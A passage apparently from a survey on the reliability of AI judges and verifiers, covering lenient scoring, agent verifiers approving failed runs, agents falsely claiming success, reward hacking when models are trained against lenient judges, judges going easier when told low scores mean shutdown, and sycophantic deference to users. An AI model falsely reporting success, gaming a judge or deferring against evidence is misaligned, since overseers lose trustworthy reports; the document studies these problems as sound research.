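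A judge's score distribution can be skewed, with most of its probability on a few high numbers. This is another possible explanation, but it describes leniency more than it explains it. The scores are also easy to shift. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an instruction to score strictly lowered the average from about 8.5 to about 5.5, but the irrelevant cues still had the same pattern of effects. A lower average therefore doesn't mean that a judge separates good work from bad any better.

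*CyclicJudge* (2026) found that a judge's strictness doesn't follow its capability, though some small models may default to high scores when they can't assess the work, as weak models are said to do. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the judges collectively ranked Gemini 3 Flash as the best model, and it was also the most generous judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest model, was neither uniformly generous nor uniformly harsh. On a second benchmark, MindEval, Gemini 3 Flash was one of the harshest judges. The study compared judges with one another, not with human labels, so it can't show whether the generous ones were wrong.

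Overloading a small judge is a better-supported cause, because Zhang and colleagues tested it experimentally. They had judges check an answer against every criterion in a single call, then against each criterion separately. With all the criteria together, Qwen2.5-3B accepted more of the good answers and rejected fewer of the bad ones. It was more likely to call a criterion satisfied at every position in the list, especially the early and middle ones. Its critiques also supported its verdicts much less often. GPT-OSS-20B changed far less. The experiment doesn't explain why the small model became more lenient, but a developer can easily repeat it with another judge by splitting the criteria into separate calls and comparing the verdicts.

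## Judges that accept good work and miss bad work

Many judges accept nearly all good work but also much of the bad, so their true positive rate (TPR) is high and their true negative rate (TNR) is low. This is easy to overlook because people often test judges on mostly good work. The pattern appears in judges of programming feedback and AI agents, and less uniformly in judges of search results. Some judges instead reject too much.

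### Feedback on student programs

In an October 2025 study, Jain and colleagues started with 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models wrote line-by-line feedback on each program, and the same 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items, and found 453 of them invalid. Of these, 362 gave wrong advice and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

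Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of valid items (the true positive rate, or TPR) but rejected less than 25 percent of invalid ones (the true negative rate, or TNR). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, at 53.5 percent, but also the lowest TPR, at 83.8 percent.

A judge with a TPR of 96 percent and a TNR of 25 percent rejects 4 percent of the good items and 25 percent of the bad ones, so a rejection is some evidence that an item is bad, but you learn very little from an acceptance. The study's project page, AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, describes a judge like this as "essentially rubber-stamping everything", which is a slight overstatement.

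The judges also tended to miss the same items. If each of the 14 had independently caught a quarter of the invalid feedback, less than 2 percent of it would have gotten past all of them. In fact, about a quarter did. This limits how much invalid feedback any vote among them can catch, including the minority veto that Jain and colleagues propose, which rejects an item if a few judges reject it.

The prompt may have made the judges more lenient. In it, Jain and colleagues told the judges that the feedback came from a teaching assistant but might be invalid. They didn't test other wordings. According to research they cite, some verifiers even accept answers with no content.

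### How rare failures hide the problem

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 96 percent and a TNR of 25 percent. At first, 92.5 percent of the system's outputs are good, as in the programming study, but in a later version only 60 percent are good.

| | 92.5% good | 60% good |
|---|---|---|
| Share the judge accepts | 94% | 88% |
| Judge's accuracy | 91% | 68% |
| Bad outputs among those accepted | 6% | 34% |

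As in the earlier portrait example, the high accuracy in the first column means little. In the second column, quality is 32.5 points lower, but the acceptance rate is only about 7 points lower. A team that watched the acceptance rate might attribute the drop to a slightly harder batch of tasks.

Rearranging the earlier formula for the acceptance rate shows why it moves so little. If g is the share of good outputs, the judge accepts

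(1 − TNR) + g × (TPR + TNR − 1) = 0.75 + 0.21g.

Each percentage point of real quality therefore raises the acceptance rate by about a fifth of a point. Someone using this judge would need roughly 15 times as many outputs as someone with perfect labels to distinguish a system whose outputs are good 92.5 percent of the time from one whose outputs are good 87.5 percent of the time.

A lenient judge can underestimate a very good system, because it still rejects a few good outputs and has hardly any bad ones to accept. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes this as a general pattern, in which raw judge scores are too high when true accuracy is low and too low when it is high. For the judge above, the switch happens at a true accuracy of about 95 percent.

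The largest error in the programming study was an underestimate. People found 92.8 percent of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2 to 97.6 percent. No judge could have overestimated that model by more than 7.2 points, since accepting everything gives 100 percent. When most of the work is good, leniency raises the average score only a little, but it still lets individual bad items through and can hide a later fall in quality.

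These calculations assume that the judge's two rates stay the same when the work changes. Jain and colleagues assume the same in the regression they use to correct judges' scores. The evidence from agents below suggests that this assumption is often wrong.

### Inflated relevance scores in search

Yu and colleagues looked for leniency in search, where most items are bad. They used passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Human assessors had graded each passage's relevance to a particular query from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The four small models from the pairwise test graded the passages on the same scale, and separately labeled them as relevant or not.

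On the four-step scale, the models overrated 45 to 67 percent of passages and underrated 5 to 12 percent. These figures may exaggerate how lenient the models are. A passage with a human grade of 0 can't be underrated, so a collection full of poor passages will produce far more overrating than underrating even if the judge isn't lenient.

The relevant-or-not verdicts allow a fairer comparison. The table gives the 2019 results. The last two columns don't appear in the paper but are calculated from its error and agreement figures, which imply that about 27 percent of the passages were relevant.

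| Judge | Overrated | Underrated | Implied TPR | Implied TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.8% | 3.7% | 86% | 48% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 20.6% | 6.1% | 77% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 72% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 11.1% | 59% | 74% |

Only Gemma shows the lopsided pattern from the programming study. Qwen and Mistral make errors at fairly similar rates on relevant and irrelevant passages, and Llama makes them more often on relevant ones. Yu and colleagues describe overrating as a system-wide bias. That is true of the number of errors, but in their relevant-or-not verdicts, three of the four models show little bias toward calling passages relevant.

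The inflated scores still matter, because marking an irrelevant passage as relevant gives a search system credit it hasn't earned. The judges' confidence doesn't help identify these errors. On the four-step scale, Gemma gave its chosen grade an average probability of 0.989 when it wrongly judged a passage relevant and 0.987 when it did so correctly.

Yu and colleagues also tested what makes a judge overrate a passage. They took passages that both people and models had called irrelevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using its words ("these orange cyprinids" get bigger throughout their lives). Another contained "goldfish" and "grow" but no information about either. A third repeated the query.

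Most models gave a 1 or a 2 to the passages with a real answer, which seems reasonable for one useful sentence above an irrelevant text. Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade when the added text only repeated the query, which should have earned nothing. Mistral and Qwen made this mistake much less often. Gemma, at least, seems to treat word overlap itself as evidence of relevance.

### Verifiers that approve failed agents

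An agent's session can contain dozens of screenshots and actions, which a verifier must use to decide whether the agent completed the task. Andrade and colleagues tested verifiers on about 1,300 sessions from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has tasks on copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, and OSWorld has tasks in desktop applications. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 47 percent of the web tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialized for computer use, succeeded in 22 percent of the desktop tasks.

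The correct verdicts came from scripts that could read the underlying state of each site or computer. Andrade and colleagues first repaired many of the web scripts, and the repaired versions matched human labels on 98 percent of a separate set of runs.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 92% | 64% |
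| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% |

The TPRs in this table span 10 points and the TNRs span 44. Anyone who chose a verifier for its high TPR would get one of the two worst at catching failures.

Common ways of improving a model's answers helped little. The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks.

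| Setup | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 44% |
| Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | 90% | 47% |
| Chain of thought, majority of eight verdicts | 92% | 48% |
| Chain of thought, two labels instead of three | 90% | 36% |
| Built-in thinking | 90% | 55% |

Majority voting fails because it makes the judge's most likely verdict even more likely, so it corrects an error only when the judge would usually get that run right. The verifier's sampled verdicts on failed web runs were correct only 48 percent of the time.

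The number of labels matters because the usual prompt offered "success", "partial success" and "failure", and Andrade and colleagues counted a partial success as a failure. When the prompt offered only two labels, the verifier called more failed runs successes. The effect was much smaller on the desktop tasks, where the TNR fell from 63 to 61 percent.

Stronger agents are harder to check. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged web runs, its TNR was 63 percent on agents built on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o, and 47 percent on an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar drop as a judge, from 42 percent on the GPT-4o agent to 28 percent on the Gemini 2.5 agent. This makes self-preference a less likely explanation. It is more likely that a better agent's failures look more like successes. If so, a TNR measured on one agent will overstate how well the judge checks a stronger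 successor.

### Approval without evidence

In one web task, an agent had to find the most specific location given for an item with a Black Friday logo. It answered "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)" at its first step, and nothing in the record of the run supported the answer. The verifier approved it anyway, and its rationale cited the product page as the source, though the agent had never visited that page.

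The answer happened to match the benchmark's key, so this run counts as a correct acceptance and raises the verifier's true positive rate (TPR), even though the verdict was unsupported.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. Its annotators failed any answer the agent hadn't obtained or verified through its environment, even if it was correct, and the judges' prompt contained the same rule. The benchmark has 1,019 runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, and 57 percent of them failed. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

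The 27 judges in this July 2026 study included newer models than Andrade and colleagues used, but they still accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. On a subset of hard cases, the best judge got fewer than 70 percent right and the average judge got 52 percent. Most of those cases came from runs that human annotators had disagreed on, so near-perfect scores would be surprising.

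Sun and colleagues found that the judges relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screen. This is risky because agents often claim success after failing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs on customer-service tasks and found that agents claimed success in 3 to 48 percent of failures, depending on the kind of task. For the same amount of human review, simple word-frequency classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best AI judge.

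Persuasive agents can't be the whole explanation, however. Andrade and colleagues withheld the agent's commentary from the verifier, which still approved many failed runs.

AI judges sometimes can't see the evidence they need. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared an AI judge with hand-written checking programs on 120 computer tasks. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 95 tasks, and the programs agreed with it on 113. A terminal window shows only the last part of what happened, so the judge had to infer the rest, while the programs could read the application's actual state. In such cases a careful verifier would answer "uncertain", but the verifiers Andrade and colleagues tested rarely did so when given that option.

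*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a related example in which an agent and its judge agree because both rely on the same outdated source. A judge that reads the same evidence as the agent tends to repeat the agent's mistakes.

### Selecting data and guiding agents

Developers often fine-tune an agent on the runs that a verifier passes. Out of 100 web runs with 47 successes, a verifier with a TPR of 90 percent and a TNR of 47 percent accepts about 42 of the successes and 28 of the 53 failures. Only 60 percent of the accepted runs are real successes. In general, the share is

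g × TPR / (g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)),

where g is the agent's success rate.

This is better than the unfiltered 47 percent, but four in ten training examples still show the agent doing the task wrongly. With a weaker agent the result is worse, even if the verifier catches a larger share of the failures. On the desktop tasks, the same verifier had a TPR of 97 percent and a TNR of 63 percent, but only 22 percent of the runs had succeeded, so about 43 percent of the runs it accepted would be real successes.

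Andrade and colleagues didn't fine-tune an agent on such data, so its effect on the finished model is an inference. They did test a verifier supervising a web agent at work. Whenever the agent declared that it had finished, the verifier either agreed or sent it back with feedback. The ordinary verifier raised the agent's success rate from 45 to 46 percent. It approved flawed work on about 30 percent of the tasks, which gave the agent no chance to correct it. The same model raised the success rate to 54 percent with Self-Grounded Verification, a method that has the verifier first describe how such a task is normally done, so the model was able to give useful feedback.

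The same problem appeared when agents retried tasks after reflecting on earlier attempts. With correct verdicts from the scripts, success rose by up to 21 points over three rounds. With the ordinary verifier, it rose only minimally and soon levelled off. A robot arm that had to hang a tool on a hook did worse with the ordinary verifier, completing the task in 16 percent of trials instead of 24 percent. But each condition had only 50 trials, so the difference is 8 successes against 12 and could easily be chance.

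A fairly lenient verifier can still be useful for stopping bad results from going out. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier checked 229 retail customer-service episodes. It rejected 83 of the 137 invalid ones (a TNR of 61 percent) and accepted 76 of the 92 correct ones (a TPR of 83 percent). This cut the share of episodes that ended with an accepted false claim of completion from 57 to 21 percent. But the verifier did little to prevent failures. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of episodes, compared with 38 percent for an agent with a minimal setup.

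### Training against a lenient judge

In reinforcement learning, a judge's errors do more than add noise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

J = r + B + ε,

where r is the true quality of the output, B is the judge's bias towards certain features of it, and ε is random noise. Training pushes J up, and it can do so by raising r or B. The random noise mostly averages out, but if there is some kind of bad answer that the judge reliably accepts, the model can learn to produce it.

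Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows this happening. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou measured accuracy separately by checking the model's answers against the correct ones, which were not used in training.

| | Before training | After training |
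|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that are correct | 21% | 20% |
| Judge's TPR | 96% | 97% |
| Judge's TNR | 35% | 9% |

The first two rows give the main result on 1,319 test questions, with the "after" figures averaged over three training runs. The rates in the last two rows come from one of those runs. The judge's initial profile was much like the one in the programming study, and training on its verdicts removed most of its remaining ability to catch errors.

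The model's wrong answers became more convincing during training, though its accuracy did not fall. Length does not explain the change, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before. These answers were cleanly laid out but had faulty arithmetic.

Zhou also ran otherwise identical training that rewarded exact matches to the correct answer. In that run, the judge's acceptance rate did not outpace accuracy, which rose by about 3 points. This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts, not the training method, caused the inflation.

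Zhou had other models judge the same answers to check whether the model was just favouring its own work. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 76 to 92 percent after the training, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 48 to 57 percent, although neither had taken part in the training. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to agree didn't solve the problem, because the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 44 to 65 percent on average over the three training runs.

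The 74-point gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth depends on the model being wrong most of the time. If a is the model's true accuracy, the gap is

(1 − a) × (1 − TNR) − a × (1 − TPR),

which can never exceed 1 − a. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy near 20 percent by making the model answer without working through the problem. When it could reason, it got about 84 percent right and the gap after training was under 9 points. A stricter judge also left less to exploit. Llama-3.1-8B, judging its own answers, initially accepted only 13 percent of the wrong ones, and training it in the same way inflated its verdicts less.

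Current models rarely fail at grade-school maths, so the exact figures matter less than the conditions that produced them. The danger is greatest when the model usually fails and the judge can't easily tell, which is probably true of many tasks that developers most want to train on. Accuracy can also be low without any artificial restriction. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, solved about 30 percent of a set of programming problems, and its own verdicts overstated its success by 28 points before any training.

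Agent developers already try to limit wrong acceptances. ZeroGUI, a training system described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), queries its judge several times about each run and requires all the verdicts to agree. The survey still lists judge reliability under sustained training as an open problem. Unanimous votes may not be enough, because Zhou's three-judge result shows that training can produce errors that all the judges accept.

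### Judges that crowd the middle or reject too much

A judge's scores can go wrong in ways other than leniency. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score a common screening test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). People rather than an AI system made the drawings, but the judges' task was otherwise much like grading portraits against a description.

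The 597 drawings included about 100 at each score, so no judge could do well by favouring one end of the scale. All of the models moved scores towards the middle. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. It gave a 5 to more of the drawings that deserved a 4 (26) than of those that deserved a 5 (22).

Adding thirty scored examples to the prompt reduced the problem without removing it. GPT-5 then scored 52 percent of the best drawings correctly, up from 22 percent, but only 41 percent of the worst, up from 35 percent.

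A judge that pulls scores towards the middle can look lenient or strict depending on what it grades. Suppose it moves every score 40 percent of the way towards 2.5. Work that deserves an average of 1 will get 1.6, and work that deserves 4 will get 3.4. Part of the overrating in search may come from this effect, since most of the passages were poor and most of the errors were small. A test on equal numbers of passages from each grade would help distinguish it from leniency.

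The position of the pass mark matters too. In the clock test, a score of 3 or below counts as possible impairment. Treating that as a rejection gives these rates:

| Judge | Share of good drawings accepted (TPR) | Share of poor drawings rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 97% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |

Three of the four judges showed the reverse of the pattern in the programming study, catching nearly all the poor drawings but rejecting more than half of the good ones. The pass mark is above the middle of the scale, so a judge that pulls scores towards the middle will fail many good drawings. GPT-5.4 was far stricter here than the older GPT-5. Strictness evidently depends on the task, the cut-off and the model, so a judge's rates on one task are a poor guide to its rates on another.

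Other papers also report strict judges. In a small airline trial from *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, the verifier rejected 7 of 17 correct episodes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies in which models graded essays lower than people did and marked down minor errors that people overlooked.

An average can make a judge look moderately strict when a few useless checks cause most of its wrong rejections. *VerifierBench* (2026) had models write programs to check agents' work. In one set of 222 programs, around 70 rejected every test case, good or bad, and accounted for more than 93 percent of the wrong rejections. The remedy is to find and replace the broken programs, since loosening every program would weaken the ones that work.

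Making a judge stricter doesn't necessarily make training safer either. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a judge's systematic wrong rejections carry over into the model trained on its verdicts. If the judge consistently rejects a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learns to refuse to give it. Using several judges doesn't prevent this when they all wrongly reject the same kind of answer.

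## What the judge is told about people, stakes and earlier scores

In most of the experiments so far, the judge had nobody to please. Sycophancy originally meant deferring to a person, so it matters whether judges also change their verdicts to suit somebody. Researchers test this by keeping the judged work fixed and changing the text around it, for example by adding an earlier score, a user's objection or a warning about the consequences of a low score.

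### Consequences for the model being graded

In April 2026, *Context Over Content* tested whether judges go easier on a model when a low score would harm it. Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included harmless answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and borderline ones, such as a description of how household chemicals react that left out the safety advice.

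Each judge evaluated every response under each of four system prompts, for 18,240 judgments in total. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

In the main result, DeepSeek-R1 judged 33.1 percent of borderline responses from the HarmBench benchmark to be unsafe with the baseline prompt and 23.3 percent with the deployment prompt. The researchers had expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter, and they call the result a paradox. But a lenient verdict helps the graded model under all three prompts, so a judge biased in that model's favour would behave this way.

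The evidence for a general effect is weaker than it looks, because the researchers' count of 58 lenient comparisons out of 72 includes some with no change. Their detailed tables show that the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Six of the 10 ties are for refusals, which Qwen never labelled unsafe even with the baseline prompt, so its rate couldn't fall.

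A split of 46 to 16 is still lopsided, but the significance test assumes the comparisons are independent, and they aren't. They cover only eight sets of responses, and each baseline result appears in three comparisons. If a judge was unusually strict in one baseline run, it would look lenient in all three.

The published averages don't match the detailed tables either. The table below gives the average percentage-point change in unsafe verdicts across HarmBench and a second benchmark, WildGuard.

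| Judge | Retraining, published | Retraining, recalculated | Shutdown, published | Shutdown, recalculated | Deployment, published | Deployment, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.5 | −1.3 | −3.0 | −1.2 | −2.7 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −3.1 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −1.7 | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.3 | −2.6 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −3.5 | −2.4 |

The overall average drop is 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 in the published figures. Five of the nine published figures match the HarmBench results alone, so they may leave out WildGuard, where the effect is weaker. Qwen became about half a point stricter on WildGuard, and with the deployment prompt, DeepSeek-R1 became stricter on all four kinds of response.

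The leniency is most consistent on HarmBench's borderline responses, where all nine comparisons show drops of 2.3 to 9.8 points. Even there, the stakes may not be the cause, because the judge is also told that it is taking part in an important evaluation. The study has no control prompt that includes this statement without mentioning consequences.

On MT-Bench, the set of ordinary chatbot questions, the deployment and shutdown prompts lowered the share of responses judged unsafe in some cases and raised it in others. DeepSeek-V3 called 73.8 percent of flawed answers unsafe with the baseline prompt and 61.3 percent with the deployment prompt. But it called 55.0 percent of refusals unsafe with the baseline prompt and 66.3 percent with the shutdown prompt.

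The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for mentions of the stakes and found none in 4,560 traces. They conclude that people can't detect the bias by reading the reasoning. That may be true, but a count of zero is suspicious and could also come from a faulty search. The search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The detailed tables also account for only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments.

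### An earlier score

When a system revises its work and submits it again, the judge's prompt may still contain the previous score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. In 192,000 attempted evaluations, eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a made-up previous score, chosen at random below 4.

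Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell the most, by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, and the share it passed fell by 14 percentage points.

These results show harsher scoring rather than more lenient scoring. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would inflate the next one. The earlier score may also be only part of the cause. In a test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, just describing the text as a revision lowered the average score from 5.00 to 4.80, and adding an attempt number and an earlier score lowered it to 4.36.

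Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that the presence of an earlier score may matter more than its value. In the creative-writing test, GPT-4.1's probabilities for the digits 4 and 5 were almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But the judge could give decimal scores, and these probabilities seem to cover only the first digit, so they would not show a change from 4.2 to 4.5. On a summarisation task, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score. That looks more like anchoring, in which an estimate moves towards a number seen beforehand.

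Seeing an earlier verdict can also make a judge less likely to correct a mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 messages that a smaller model had misclassified in a system for screening marketing campaigns. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of them when it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3 percent when it did. If the first judge was too lenient, a second judge may therefore be less likely to catch the error if it sees the first verdict.

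All of this could happen without the judge trying to please anyone. The judge wasn't told that the earlier scores were random, and a person might reasonably give some weight to a previous examiner's mark.

### Who made the work

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the claimed author. Ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored sets of 20 story ideas that models had picked from a fixed list of 200. The ideas were already written, so the judges couldn't recognise their own style. On a seven-point scale, sets labelled as the judge's own selection scored 0.43 points higher than the same sets labelled as another model's. All ten judges showed this preference, and which model had really chosen the ideas made no measurable difference.

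Part of the gap comes from judges marking other models down. GPT-5.5 scored work labelled as another model's 0.34 points lower than unlabelled sets, but scored work labelled as its own almost the same as unlabelled sets. Claude Opus 4.7 scored work labelled as its own 0.28 points higher than unlabelled sets and barely changed its scores for work labelled as another model's.

This is favouritism towards the judge itself, so it doesn't show what happens when a user claims to be the author. The closest evidence is Sharma and colleagues' feedback experiment, in which assistants commented more warmly on a text when the user claimed to have written it.

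Labels can also suggest that a source is reliable. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two answers with invented labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42 percent when the dates were swapped. Crediting the first answer to a human expert instead of an unknown source had a smaller effect, raising the share of times GPT-4o chose it from 44 to 62 percent.

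The judges' written reasons never mentioned the labels. This is more convincing evidence of hidden influence than the keyword search, although the reasons were short and came after the choice. Each figure comes from 100 pairs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Dessai (2026), in *GradeTrap*, compared the influence of a student with that of an authority. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions on a marked worksheet rather than grading it, and were told to ignore any answers or comments on it. Each question was a trade-off with two defensible answers. Dessai first found which answer each model preferred, then added the other one to the worksheet.

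| Where the other answer appeared | Share of trials in which the models gave it |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.2% |
| As the student's answer | 5.2% |
| On a card headed as an alternative answer | 5.4% |
| On a card headed as a peer review | 7.2% |
| On a card headed as a teacher's review | 12.3% |
| On a card headed as the official answer key | 24.9% |

The student's answer had little effect, and the 3-point increase could be due to chance. The official key had a much larger effect, even though the student's answer on the same worksheet agreed with the model's original preference. Dessai's results therefore suggest trust in authority more than a tendency to please the student. An answer key is usually good evidence, but these models had instructions to disregard it.

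### A user who disagrees

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, came closer to isolating deference. They had eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model a different answer generated by another model. In one condition, the model saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate one, as a judge would. In the others, the model received the second answer as a user's reply.

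| How the other answer appeared | All switches | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 44% | 31% | 56% |
| User's reply, with reasoning | 56% | 45% | 66% |
| User's reply, answer only, in neutral wording | 24% | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 54% | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 85% | 76% | 93% |

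The first two rows contain the same arguments, but the models switched more often when one of the arguments seemed to come from a user. They abandoned more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones, so they mainly became more willing to switch. The difference was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, at 86 percent against 57 percent. GPT-4o mini instead switched more often in the side-by-side condition.

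The person may not be the only cause of the difference, because the user's reply also came after the model had committed to an answer. A cleaner test would keep the two-step format and attribute the same reply either to the user or to another program.

The prompts in the last three rows contain no reasoning, yet the switching rate ranges from 24 to 85 percent. In the neutral version, the model was asked to weigh the new answer against its previous analysis, while "The answer should be C" sounds more like a correction, or even an instruction. Some of these switches may therefore come from obedience instead of agreement.

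In *Check My Work?* (2025), GPT-4.1 nano generally became more likely to choose whichever options the user mentioned, regardless of how plausible they had been at first. The researchers interpret this as sycophancy. But the model might also be more likely to repeat an option's letter just because it appears in the prompt, so a test of deference should include the same letter in a neutral context.

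### Users and images

The best-known tests of visual sycophancy mostly measure how models answer questions, not how they grade. They are relevant to judges because they show when a remark can influence a model more than the image does.

*PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) gave models each of 2,003 questions with no hint, a correct hint or a wrong one, such as "I see 4 bananas here" for a picture with two. Qwen-VL-Max solved 43 percent of the visual puzzles without a hint, 100 percent with a correct hint and 3 percent with a wrong one. It evidently relied almost completely on the hint. Following a hint may be a sensible guess when a model can't solve a puzzle, but that doesn't explain why wrong hints made Qwen fail nearly all the puzzles it had solved without a hint.

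Across all the questions, wrong hints turned a right answer into a wrong one 5 percent of the time for GPT-5 and 23 percent for Janus-Pro-7B. The study also reports that GPT-5's accuracy was identical with wrong hints and without hints in all six image categories. That looks like a copying error, so the 5 percent figure is probably more reliable.

The remark's effect depends on its wording. Rahman and colleagues report that a suggestive tone had the most influence in MM-SY, an earlier benchmark that varied the tone of users' objections. In August 2026, *Talked Out of the Truth* compared five kinds of pressure on five newer models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly without pressure. In the single-message version, a plain statement of the wrong answer changed the model's answer in 58 percent of cases on average. Claimed authority did so in 45 percent, supposed agreement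 among other people in 40 percent, the user's stated belief in 30 percent and the user's expressed confidence in 24 percent.

If these changes were mainly due to deference, the user's belief and confidence should influence the models more than a plain statement does. The models may instead have treated the statement as information in the question. This is only one possible reading, but it fits the finding that an incorrect remark can override the image even when the user states no wishes.

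Repeated pressure affected models differently. When the pressure came in a second message, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rate rose from 40 to 51 percent, while Grok-4.2-Reasoning's fell from 37 to 11 percent. Having already given the right answer seems to have made Grok, but not Claude, less susceptible to the pressure.

*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, 2026) tested a situation closer to a disputed verdict, in which thirteen models made moral judgments about images and a user then disagreed without offering new evidence. Sycophancy rates averaged 34 to 43 percent for open models and 7 to 16 percent for commercial ones. The models changed right judgments to wrong ones much more often than the reverse. Part of that difference could reflect how many judgments were right to begin with, but a user's displeasure alone is no reason to reverse any of them.

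### Leniency with nobody to please

Cai and colleagues' October 2026 study provides the clearest example of leniency without social pressure. They had 14 judges accept or reject answers to questions about pictures, keeping the answers fixed while varying the explanations that came with them. No user gave an opinion or objected to a verdict.

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted (TPR) | Wrong answers rejected (TNR) |
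|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 42.4% |
| An ordinary explanation | 87.4% | 29.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 28.6% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 29.9% |

An explanation made judges more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. To find out whether they had become worse at telling the two apart, Cai and colleagues used two standard measures from signal detection theory. In terms of TPR and TNR, these are

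d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

c = ½ [z(TNR) − z(TPR)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the judge separates correct and wrong answers better. A lower c means that it accepts answers more readily.

With the averages from the first two rows, these formulas give a d′ of 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with one, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. With an explanation, the judges were about as good at separating correct from wrong answers, but they accepted answers more readily. This shift is hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points.

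The content of the explanation mattered. Generic filler made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation from a different question made them much stricter. Persuasive arguments using 41 techniques, including threats, worked no better on average than ordinary explanations. Explanations didn't make every judge more lenient, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation.

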